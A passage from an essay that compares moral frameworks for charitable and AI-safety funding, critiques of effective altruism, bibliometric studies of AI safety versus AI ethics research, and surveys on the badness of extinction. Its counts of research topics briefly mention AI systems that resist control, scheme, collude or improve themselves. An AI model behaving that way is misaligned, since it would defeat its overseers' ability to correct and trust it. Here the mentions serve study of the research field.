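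Clatterbuck and colleagues notice part of this difficulty when they say that "worse off" could mean poorest, in the worst health or historically marginalised, and that whoever fills in the form has to choose. Adding a heading for past injustice would help identify the right beneficiaries, but it would still treat redress as a benefit that anyone could provide. Part of the point of redress is that it comes from those who did the wrong or gained from it.

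### Replies from philosophers

Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen later edited *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), a book of essays against effective altruism. In *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Pettigrew denies that effective altruism requires a kind of impartiality that conflicts with care ethics. You could care far more about your family than about strangers and still have good reason to give part of your salary to a malaria charity, because the money would help strangers so much more. Pettigrew also thinks that many effective altruists do what care ethicists recommend, since they respond with sympathy to particular people's suffering and extend that sympathy to everyone. He suggests that they are trying to take in everyone's point of view rather than detach themselves from every point of view.

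His main example is Peter Singer, who paid for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's and later said it was probably not the best use of the money. Adams thought Singer should have defended his choice. Pettigrew points out that care in a British nursing home costs about £800 a week, or roughly £200,000 over five years. By effective altruists' estimates, that would prevent the deaths of fifty children. Pettigrew allows that Singer may have been entitled to spend the money on his mother, but finds it understandable that the comparison troubled Singer.

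This is a good reply to anyone who thinks care ethics tells rich people to look after only their own relatives. Pettigrew observes that when a rich person's circle is mostly other rich people, caring only for that circle perpetuates inequality. But he treats special ties as larger weights in a sum, as a scorer would, and many care ethicists would object to that. He shows that people who believe in care ethics can often agree with effective altruists about where to give, but he doesn't show that a score can express their reasons.

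Although Pettigrew defends the movement, he also agrees with critics that it can be paternalistic, because it spends much more effort measuring people's well-being than asking them what they want. As a counterexample, he notes that GiveWell, which recommends charities, long supported GiveDirectly, which gives poor families cash to use as they like. He accepts, too, that people often know better than outsiders what will work in their own communities. Two contributors to the book explain that campaigns for meat substitutes will do little for people outside Brazilian cities or in poor American neighbourhoods, who can't afford the products and live far from shops that sell them.

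This local knowledge is about facts, whereas Crary claims that some people are better placed to see what is valuable or unjust. One can accept that some people know local facts better without accepting Crary's claim. A foundation can obtain local facts by asking and then put them into its usual calculations, but if Crary is right about values, it would have to abandon those calculations.

Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, argues that effective altruism's core claims don't depend on utilitarianism. He defends "beneficentrism", the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among the central projects of one's life. Someone can hold this view and also believe that some acts are forbidden, or that parents owe more to their own children. He suggests that people could first meet their special obligations, if these are limited, and then try to do as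 much good as possible with what is left.

Chappell also answers Crary, Gruen and Adams, who had written that effective altruism's methods can't address historical injustice because it can't be quantified. He says they never explain why it can't be. Effective altruists make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, and he sees no clear reason why the harms of racism should be harder to estimate. He adds that effective altruists should support fighting injustice if the evidence suggests it would do more good than the alternatives, and that without such evidence critics have no grounds for preferring it.

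The comparison with extinction is a strong objection to effective altruists who quantify the far future but leave out injustice because it is too vague. It is a weaker objection to Crary, who thinks estimates of either are meaningless. Chappell's second argument also assumes that we should prefer whichever option does more good on a common scale, which Crary denies. Someone might think, for example, that a country should compensate the people it enslaved even if the money would do more good elsewhere.

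In *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism*, Berkey reduces the movement to three commitments: that people's needs and interests give us strong reasons to help them, that the interests of people everywhere matter equally when we decide where to give, and that we should rely on evidence about what works. Someone who holds all three can still believe it is wrong to steal from a rich neighbour to feed the poor. Berkey and Pettigrew differ on impartiality, which Berkey regards as essential, at least in charity. On Berkey's account, a person who sees as much reason to help fellow citizens as to help foreigners, even when the foreigners would benefit far more, is not an effective altruist.

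Amy Berg (2018), in *Effective Altruism*, asks what would happen if the effective altruism movement accepted anyone who gives effectively according to their own values. Anne supports reproductive healthcare for very poor women abroad, Beatriz supports it in the United States, and Chuck gives to his sister's organisation, which improves already adequate care in a wealthy town. All three sincerely hold the values they promote, so if the movement approves of Anne and Beatriz because their gifts express their values, it has no reason to criticise Chuck. Berg concludes that effective altruism needs a single, impartial standard for judging gifts and cannot become much more inclusive. This standard excludes people who deny that such a standard exists, though not everyone who rejects consequentialism. That supports Crary's claim about whom the movement cannot include, although Berg doesn't argue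 that the movement should change.

Chappell and Berkey show that an effective altruist can consistently believe in rights, but they don't show that the movement's lists represent rights accurately. Accuracy here matters more for a plan that relies on coercion or secrecy than for ordinary charity, since handing out mosquito nets seldom violates anyone's rights.

### Possible repairs

One fix is to ask people to describe their own views. A committed Kantian would probably have caught the confusion between not harming and averting harm. But Kantians disagree among themselves, so the result depends on who is asked, and a Kantian filling in the same five headings will have trouble expressing a prohibition. People can also describe their own values inaccurately. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite research in which models built from people's choices between pairs of options predicted their later choices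 better than the rules they had written for themselves, and the participants also preferred the models. They propose asking bioethics experts what each view implies for particular policies, to see how much the answers agree.

Another repair is to treat some duties as limits. Instead of subtracting points for a forbidden act, we remove it from the options and score what remains. *Bounded Morality* (2026) expresses this formally. If *A* is the set of available acts and *C* is a set of rules, the admissible acts are

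{*a* in *A* : *a* satisfies every rule in *C*}.

No benefit can justify an act that the rules exclude, so the secret study stays ruled out. But the set of permitted acts shrinks as we consider more people and a longer future, and it may end up empty. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans and each rule independently excludes a tenth of those that remain. About 98 plans remain after 22 rules, and only about one after 66.

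Limits are also difficult to apply under risk. Almost any research has some chance of wronging someone, so a rule against taking any such chance would forbid nearly all of it. *Duty and Doubt* observes that consequentialism fits well with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, whereas deontologists have had no systematic account of their own. The people who build scoring tools are hardly to blame for that gap. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses a proposal to ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This makes absolute rules usable, but small chances add up. If a laboratory ignores any risk below one in a thousand and runs 1,000 independent experiments, each with a 0.9 in a thousand risk of wronging someone, the chance that it does so at least once is about 59 per cent.

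Moral uncertainty makes limits even harder to handle. If an option is ruled out whenever any view forbids it, we get the Jansenists' standard, and 2 per cent credence in a view that forbids all deception is enough to rule deception out. We could count prohibitions only from views with at least, say, 20 per cent credence, but then, as with My Favourite Theory, dividing a view into similar versions could change the result.

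*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories in order of priority instead of adding up their scores. In its example, a utilitarian theory conflicts with an absolute ban on stealing. If the ban ranks higher, no amount of utility can justify a theft. If utilitarianism ranks higher, the ban affects the decision only when the options have equal utility. Someone 51 per cent confident in one theory and 49 per cent confident in the other would have to let the first decide almost every case.

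A robustness test can avoid some of these losses, because it doesn't need to combine the views. A Kantian could report that the secret study is forbidden and the volunteer study is permitted. The first verdict clearly counts as negative, but it's less clear that "permitted" is positive, since most Kantians would also permit the company to run no study at all. Counting every permission as support would make a plan look much more popular than it is. It would be more accurate to say that consequentialists favour the plan and Kantians have no objection to it.

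A foundation could also invite a few people with different views to read the actual proposal and explain in writing what they think of it. This comes closest to what Crary wants, because the reviewers could object to things that no heading covered. It would be slow, another panel might reach a different verdict, and the foundation would still have to decide whom to invite.

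## Which harms count as catastrophes

A reviewer can judge only what the foundation asks her to judge, even if she reads the whole proposal and answers in her own words. Suppose a utilitarian, a defender of rights and a theorist of racial justice each receive ten applications and are asked which would do most to prevent human extinction. They may well agree, because the answer depends mainly on facts about AI and hardly at all on their moral disagreements. If the foundation instead asked the same three reviewers how to make AI less harmful, those disagreements could lead them to different projects. The utilitarian might still choose the extinction project, while the defender of rights might prefer to help people appeal against automated decisions, and the theorist of racial justice might want to audit the face recognition software that police use.

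Critics say that people in AI safety nearly always ask the narrower question. Lazar and Nelson (2023) made an early version of this complaint in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science*. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a *sociotechnical* approach, which studies AI together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both present and future dangers.

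Whether the question is too narrow depends on what the field is for. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) contrasts two definitions. On the "Safety Conception", AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, privacy and the private concentration of power. On the "Catastrophic Conception", it deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers would accept the first definition if asked, but often speak and act as if the second were true. Policymakers have drawn the boundary differently at different times. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under the heading of safety.

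Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the first definition, partly because a field's boundaries affect whose research gets priority and which experts governments consult. But they concede that some questions about power and legitimacy are not about harm. A company might run an AI system that decides who gets a mortgage, harm nobody, and still have no right to that much power over people's lives. A foundation would miss this problem even if it asked about every kind of harm.

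### What safety researchers publish

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. One model sorted each paper into ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second model coded the ethics and safety papers in detail and dropped those in which that concern was minor, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

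Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. About 11 per cent of safety abstracts mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics abstracts. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

But safety researchers rarely publish on catastrophes at these conferences either. Of the safety papers, 28, or 1.3 per cent, are mainly about controlling AI systems that might resist control, scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks. Nearly three quarters are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a separate count posted on LessWrong, covers three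 of the same conferences. In its figures, the same four topics make up about 4 per cent of safety papers.

Older and broader research shows a similar pattern. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases in November 2023 for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, screened nearly 2,800 in all, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data that makes a classifier unreliable. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its decisions. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behavior", included the few papers on existential risk. Kasirzadeh's later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), reports that about two thirds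 of the papers proposed or tested a concrete way of reducing some risk.

Searching for "robust" inevitably brought in a lot of ordinary engineering, some of it by people who may not have considered their work AI safety. All these counts also miss much of the work on catastrophic risk, which often appears on forums and in company reports. And a researcher may study interpretability because they fear extinction, without saying so in the abstract. Still, most published safety research is about making models work properly, so it is wrong to describe it as a literature about extinction that has crowded out research on discrimination.

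The complaint that the question is too narrow fits company policies better. Many large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no threshold for discrimination. But companies can evidently include both kinds of harm if they want to. In NVIDIA's framework, "unlawful discrimination at scale" triggers a review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results from ordinary use.

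The complaint also applies to some donors. The book chapter *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes philanthropy in this area as unusually focused on technical rather than social issues.

### Wynter's argument about "Man"

Silva and Oduro explain the pattern with an argument from the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter holds that a society's description of what it is to be human affects whose well-being people try to protect. Christian societies once defined being human in religious terms. The modern West replaced that definition with a secular figure, rational, white and well-off, whom Wynter calls *Man*. Europeans justified slavery and colonialism by treating Black and Indigenous people as less than fully human by this standard. Wynter's central claim is that Man is *overrepresented*, meaning that people mistake one group's picture of itself for a picture of humanity,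 so protecting that group looks like protecting everyone.

On this account, people in AI safety who talk about saving humanity mean saving it from dangers that would harm Man. An event that killed everyone counts as a catastrophe because it would harm him, while a health algorithm that refers too few Black patients for treatment counts as bias because it would not. Silva and Oduro also draw on Gebru and Torres's claim that the movement has roots in eugenics.

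They derived three expectations from Wynter, said what would count against each, and found that all three held. The first was that research on racial harm would not appear where safety research does. The second was that safety researchers would seldom use evidence from people or from systems in use. The third was that papers would describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem.

These results show where research on racial harm appears and how researchers describe it, but not why. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm counts as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. But they don't measure severity or compare harms to Black people with similar harms to white people. If the distinction depended on who is harmed, we would expect safety papers to discuss AI harms that fall mainly on well-off white people, but nearly nine in ten safety abstracts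 mention no harm to any social group. About 94 per cent of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and only about 1 per cent study people. An engineering culture that measures models would produce the same result, regardless of whom its members regarded as human.

Silva and Oduro could reply that researchers who study models without studying users have already assumed a standard user, and that Wynter explains who that is. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because papers that leave out everybody would then support it just as much as papers that leave out only Black people.

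### How much of the gap comes from the coding

Some of the gap follows from the study's definitions. The study gives each paper a single class, and its definition of ethics includes discrimination, so a paper on social bias in a language model goes into ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. For example, a paper showing that a filter for toxic language blocks harmless posts in African American English would concern both race and a safety measure. The rules would probably class it as ethics, so it would not count as a safety paper that mentions race.

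Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they say do not depend on how a paper is classified. But one of these, how often safety papers engage with race, does depend on it, because the classification determines which papers count as safety papers.

Another measure is vocabulary. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in safety terms, including those that also use ethics terms. The model coded vocabulary separately from the class, so it is better evidence. But most of these abstracts come from ethics researchers, who may not want to call racism a safety problem, so we can't infer much from their choice of words about whether safety researchers would accept it as one.

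The remaining measure is where papers on race appear. The three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of them but only 2.5 per cent of all the papers in the study. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most machine learning papers are not about harm of any kind. A fairer comparison includes only papers on safety or ethics. At the four machine learning conferences, 30 of 3,307 such papers focus on race, or just under 1 per cent, while the study's figures imply about 9 per cent at the ethics conferences. Reclassifying safety papers as ethics papers, or the reverse, could not remove this difference, because the comparison counts both together. However, it covers machine learning conferences in general, not just the safety researchers who attend them.

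The gap between 11 and 78 per cent may partly reflect the coding rules, which do not count catastrophic risk alone as social harm. An abstract that warns AI could kill everyone might therefore be coded as mentioning no harm to people. The rules cannot explain the whole gap, because 37 per cent of safety abstracts describe no harm at all.

The number of safety papers depends heavily on the definition. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of the papers in Silva and Oduro's collection as safety. Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27 per cent of these as safety, and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed far more often on which papers were about ethics.

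The imaginary paper about the toxicity filter resembles several real ones. Researchers have found that detoxifying language models, detecting hate speech and alignment training can all harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. They published this work as ethics. I would give these few papers more weight than the count of 8, because a safety team that never reads them may not know that its safeguards are hurting people.

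Ethics researchers also neglect some topics. Only 58 of the 4,226 ethics papers are mainly about labour, including the work of people who label data for AI companies, and 42 are about perspectives from the Global South. If the foundation replaced its safety researchers with ethicists, it would hear much more about discrimination but perhaps not much more about exploitation.

### Separate authors, overlapping problems

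Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. They sorted the papers using a language model and lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Tracing chains of co-authors up to five steps long, they could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, somewhat fewer than the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had been random.

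Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because 5 per cent of authors lie on 88 per cent of the shortest paths between them. However, the figure was still 86 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have a great many co-authors, which would be true without any divide. About half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists, which suggests that the fields overlap more in topics than in co-authorship.

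Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined that overlap by comparing 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from research groups' websites. They gave each paper up to three labels from either field's list of risks, which avoids the single-label problem. They still classified each paper as ethics or safety by where they had found it.

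A comparison of AI ethics and AI safety papers found seven concerns that the fields share, including opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Environmental inequality, software that manages workers, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions came up almost only in ethics papers, while AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another came up almost only in safety papers. Safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over the years, although this may partly be because researchers now use AI tools that make their writing sound alike.

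Concentrated power is less neglected than critics suggest. The safety papers discuss AI-assisted coups and risks that accumulate gradually across society. But a coup is sudden and illegal, so someone looking out for coups could overlook a few companies that gain as much power lawfully over twenty years.

### Why the focus is narrow

Critics usually attribute AI safety's focus on extinction to moral assumptions. For a total utilitarian, extinction would prevent so many future lives that almost no present injustice could compare. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He answered that once we are all extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". They take this as a sign of how the movement ranks harms. But Tegmark had just said that extinction was not in the very distant future, which is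 a factual claim rather than a moral one. His conclusion doesn't follow in any case, because if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, there is a 90 per cent chance that people will have to live with the surveillance.

Many researchers may not have a worked-out moral theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values, relying heavily on people's preferences instead. This makes it less likely that each researcher chose a topic by calculating the value of the distant future, though they may still have inherited their priorities from people who did.

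Different factual beliefs could produce the same disagreement between people who share the same ethics. Suppose two people care only about those now alive and give every death equal weight. One thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill all eight billion of us, which is 400 million deaths in expectation. The other puts the chance at one in ten million, which is 800 deaths. We would expect their priorities to differ. Bristow and colleagues think different estimates of the probability of out-of-control AI are arguably one root of the divide between the two camps, though they think the camps' values differ as well. The EA Surveys also support this explanation, since effective altruists grew more concerned about AI while their support for longtermism fell slightly.

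Finally, the narrow focus could be a division of labour. A heart surgeon can specialise without thinking that teeth don't matter, and we wouldn't expect surgeons and dentists to write many papers together. This defence works only if somebody else does the other job and has the money for it, and if someone handles problems that belong to both fields, such as safety filters that discriminate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence" and warn that such shared problems can be neglected. A donor who funds only work on catastrophes may be relying on other donors to fund the rest, or may think the rest is less important.

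A survey could help separate these explanations by asking safety researchers what they would work on if they became convinced that the chance of an AI catastrophe was one in ten million. Those moved by the number of future lives at stake would probably turn to other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics. Those moved by the danger to people now alive would look for whatever else harms them most, which might be discriminatory software or malaria. Those who had only been doing their share of a larger job would presumably say that work on discrimination was just as important all along and that they would have supported more money for it.

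The survey could also describe two AI failures that are equally likely and would kill the same number of people, one in a single accident and the other through years of biased medical decisions. Respondents who would spend much less on preventing the second could not justify this by its probability. Changing the race and wealth of the victims would test Silva and Oduro's claim directly. Someone could check whether the division of labour works by looking at whether safety teams change their filters after ethics researchers report that the filters discriminate.

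Nobody seems to have done any of this, so the explanations remain hard to weigh. Factual beliefs probably account for much of the worry about extinction, because anyone who thinks extinction is fairly likely has reason to worry on almost any moral view. They don't explain as well why someone would put a tiny reduction in that risk ahead of a large and certain reduction in injustice, since that priority usually depends on an assumption about future people. Researchers' training and habits may explain the typical conference paper on interpretability better than their factual beliefs or moral views do.

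### Justice and extinction

Adding a view centred on justice to the list would not necessarily count against work on extinction. An AI catastrophe would kill the world's poorest people along with everyone else, although they had the least say in building the technology and gained the least from it. It would also end any chance of making up for past wrongs. Silva and Oduro argue that harm to Black people is catastrophic too, and that a field which ignores it cannot protect everyone. They do not argue that extinction is unimportant. In *AGI and longtermist abstractions*, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on present and near-future harms, says that it takes long-term risks seriously. But it sees gaps and weaknesses in longtermism and effective altruism, and thinks that outsized attention to superintelligence or artificial general intelligence makes it harder to govern AI well.

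The theorist of racial justice might therefore approve the foundation's grant for the same reason as the other reviewers and still ask why none of the ten applications came from people whom AI systems already treat unfairly. Those people would have had little reason to apply if the foundation had invited only proposals for preventing extinction.

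## Whether it is a fault that the values are unrepresentative

A foundation's staff may have different moral values from the people it never invites to apply, but that difference alone doesn't show that the staff are wrong. In *Democratising Risk*, which they circulated as a paper in 2021 before it became a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp argue that relying on one unusual set of values is dangerous even if nobody has shown that the values are mistaken. They discuss the study of existential risk in general, with AI as one example.

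### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, which they describe as a combination of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists hope for posthumans, who may be digital minds as well as enhanced people. Strong longtermism is the view that many decisions should put the long-run future first. Someone who holds all three views will think the future could be enormously more valuable than the present, and that almost nothing could be worse than losing it.

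These beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. In his early papers on existential risk, Bostrom counts anything that permanently prevents *technological maturity*, which is roughly the greatest achievable productivity and control over nature, as an existential catastrophe. If people lived on Earth for another billion years, sustainably and as equals, but made no more major inventions, that would be an existential catastrophe by his definition, just like a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find that strange.

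Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice*, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, sounds more neutral. He leaves the question of what that potential is to a future "Long Reflection", a patient discussion among everyone. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential until we know what it is. They also think that Ord's examples favour a technological future, since he counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe. They ask why people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality should find a future without industry abhorrent.

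A commenter on the EA Forum replied that nearly half of all children would die young. This is a good answer because people with very different moral views would be horrified by that, so the example doesn't show that Ord's definition depends on transhumanism. Bostrom's billion peaceful years are a better example, because it is hard to explain why they would be so terrible without appealing to something like the techno-utopian beliefs.

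### Rare beliefs and dangerous ones

The evidence that few people hold these beliefs is fairly thin. Cremer and Kemp point out that most philosophers aren't consequentialists, let alone total utilitarians. For transhumanism, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey describes people who join a transhumanist association, but it doesn't measure how many others would agree with some of its ideas, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows.

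They are probably right that the combination is rare, though. If a third of people held each belief, and the beliefs were independent, fewer than 4 per cent would hold all three. In practice the beliefs support one another, so the overlap would be larger, but it can't be larger than the share of people who hold the least common belief.

Being rare doesn't make a view wrong, as Cremer and Kemp concede. Hardly anyone in 1700 thought that women should vote. But they argue that when we are uncertain about both ethics and the facts, relying on a single view that most people would reject is risky. They especially worry about *response risk*, the danger that an attempt to prevent one disaster causes another. During the Cold War, the threat of sudden nuclear attack served to justify giving the American president sole power to launch the country's nuclear weapons and surrounding them with secrecy.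 Cremer and Kemp think this made the United States less democratic without necessarily making it safer.

Ordinary fear of death, without any unusual moral theory, was enough to make people afraid of nuclear war and to produce the emergency powers. If concern about extinction had a broader moral basis, such powers might even become easier to justify, because more people would support them.

Total utilitarianism adds a further danger because it can recommend very large sacrifices. According to Cremer and Kemp, the techno-utopian approach could favour letting a billion living people die to very slightly improve the chance of an intergalactic civilisation. They think no diverse group would consider this trade. This argument is stronger than the one from nuclear history. But consulting other moral views reduces the danger only if they can affect the decision, and under expected choiceworthiness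 the view with the largest stakes often determines the choice anyway.

### Separating the risk from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the field into separate subjects. Scientists would study what could cause a global catastrophe and how likely it is to kill everyone. Philosophers would study how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are desirable. A virologist could then estimate the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone without having an opinion about digital minds.

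Giving separate figures for extinction and for other existential catastrophes would prevent some confusion. Ord's widely quoted estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century includes permanent collapse and dystopia, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction. Anyone who disagrees with Ord about what counts as a dystopia should want to see the two figures separately.

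The division works less well for outcomes that fall between the subjects. If AI systems left everyone alive but under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, a researcher who studies only extinction would ignore this outcome, although nearly every moral view condemns it. Cremer and Kemp suggest that philosophers start by identifying dystopias that most theories of value reject, which would cover such cases. Separating the subjects makes the moral assumptions easier to see, but someone still has to decide which risks deserve a scientist's time, and that is partly a moral decision.

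### Replies on the EA Forum

When Cremer and Kemp announced the paper on the EA Forum, they wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Several funders replied that such criticism would not count against anyone, and William MacAskill offered to help find money for more of it. Both accounts could be true, because researchers who wrongly expect to lose their grants will still withhold objections that funders would have welcomed.

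Other readers disputed the argument itself. One commenter thought that far weaker premises would lead to much the same priorities, and gave the example of someone with no interest in transhumanism who hopes that eight billion ordinary humans will go on living happily on Earth for 100,000 years. This person gives each future person 1 per cent of the weight of a living one. The commenter thought such a person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

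If people live for 80 years, that future contains 10 trillion lives. If each counts for 1 per cent as much as a living person, together they count for as much as 100 billion living people, more than twelve times the number alive now. We can compare a plan that reduces the risk of extinction with one that saves 1,000 people today by asking how large the reduction must be for the first plan to be better on each view.

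| View | Smallest reduction that beats saving 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 1 in 8 million |
| The commenter's modest view | About 1 in 108 million |
| Total utilitarianism, with 10^14 future lives | About 1 in 100 billion |

All three views favor a plan that reduces the risk by one in a million, the figure assumed for the foundation's grant. So the commenter is right about plans with fairly large effects. Only the total utilitarian would prefer a one-in-a-billion reduction to saving 1,000 people, and nobody can measure an effect that small. The modest view also permits a billion years without new inventions, so it could easily differ from the techno-utopian approach on how fast to develop technology.

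Another commenter questioned whether a field should be representative. Groups with different values can specialise, and each does best by its own standards if it has extra influence over what it cares about most. Few people mind, for example, that birdwatchers are overrepresented in ornithology. If longtermists care unusually strongly about existential risk, other people may lose little by leaving the subject to them.

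But birdwatchers' mistakes don't endanger everybody else. A second reader replied that specialisation becomes harder to defend as its effects on other people grow. The first answered that a small research field can't dominate policy, because modern democracies consult many groups before making a major change. This is a reasonable answer about legislation, but it is less reassuring about an AI company that decides to train a more dangerous system, or a donor who decides which research will exist by the time legislators ask for advice. Cremer and Kemp observe that the field was already influencing governments when they wrote, and that Boris Johnson had cited Ord while British prime minister.

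Some people in the field said they didn't recognise themselves in the description. One had worked on existential risk for five or six years without ever feeling drawn to strong longtermism or transhumanism. This person came from hospital safety and public health, and saw human extinction as the extreme case of the same problem. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated the objection. They present the techno-utopian approach as an "ideal type", which no author has to match exactly, just as no country has to match the ideal type of capitalism.

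That defence is fair when they criticise Bostrom's definitions, which anyone can read, but less fair when they describe the values of everyone in the field. The public health specialist also gives a reason to doubt that the techno-utopian beliefs are necessary for the work, since people evidently do it without them.

### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

To judge how unusual the field's values are, we need to know what other people think. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. They then used a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to find out why.

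Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. With eight billion people alive, the second outcome kills 6.4 billion and the third kills 1.6 billion more, so the first difference is greater if deaths are what matter. Someone who cares greatly about humanity's lost future will think the second difference is greater, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. Schubert and colleagues call this judging extinction *uniquely bad*.

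Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans did so. Others answered different versions of the question.

| What participants considered | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| People dying, with no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras dying instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People becoming sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People dying, with a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
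| People dying, with a wonderful future for humanity if it survives | 77% | 67% |

By contrast, 24 of 28 people who named existential risk as their most important cause judged extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The sample was small and came from effective altruist newsletters and social media groups. Still, a gap this wide is good evidence that people devoted to preventing extinction tend to think about it differently from the public.

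The result also bears on the commenter's modest view, which gives future people 1 per cent of the weight of living ones. Even with so small a weight, killing the last 20 per cent would mean losing 1.6 billion present lives and the equivalent of 100 billion more, so extinction is uniquely bad by a wide margin. Most of the public don't spontaneously judge the case that way.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that people might come closer to the experts' view if they thought harder. In both countries, participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They may be right, but the reminder about long-term consequences presented only one side's main consideration. A reminder about the terror and grief of the people dying might have moved the answers the other way.

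More recent research suggests that the basic judgement extends beyond Britain and America. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that about 69 per cent of an American sample and 70 per cent of a Chinese one thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Fewer than one in ten in either sample thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. The Chinese sample had only 143 people, all recruited online.

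When asked about extinction alone, 63 per cent of the Americans agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. This gives some support to the argument for specialisation, since most people seem to care more about other things.

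People gave preventing extinction a low priority even though they thought extinction could happen. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant at 15 per cent, but they said the chance would have to be 30 or 40 per cent for prevention to become the top priority. Even a 5 per cent chance means 400 million expected deaths, so most participants were evidently not ranking priorities by expected deaths. Coleman and colleagues gave some Americans 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value and told them to use it, but their priorities stayed the same.

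### Do people want more people?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, surveyed American volunteers online on a question that divides total utilitarianism from the person-affecting view. They described a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, and asked what difference one additional person would make. On a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better, adding an extremely happy person scored 5.1 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.1. So participants didn't share the person-affecting view that creating happy people is neutral.

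The participants weren't total utilitarians either. They preferred a happy civilisation of 10,000 people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion people to ten billion, even though the descriptions ruled out overcrowding and shortages. The median participant's ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million, which gives little support to the goal of filling the galaxy.

If these answers are reliable, the average participant agreed with neither of the foundation's two listed views about population. A list can therefore include the main positions in a philosophical debate and still leave out what many people outside that debate think.

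There are good reasons to be careful about these answers. The Unjournal, which commissions expert reviews of published research, obtained two for this study, and David Reinstein summarised them. One reviewer worried that the questions forced people to think in utilitarian terms and then treated their answers as moral views. In one experiment, fewer than half the participants noticed that two populations had the same total happiness. The reviewer also objected to averaging the answers of people who disagree, because the average may be nobody's opinion. In a discussion of *The psychology of population ethics*, a commenter suspected that people who welcome an extra happy person are partly thinking of the parents.

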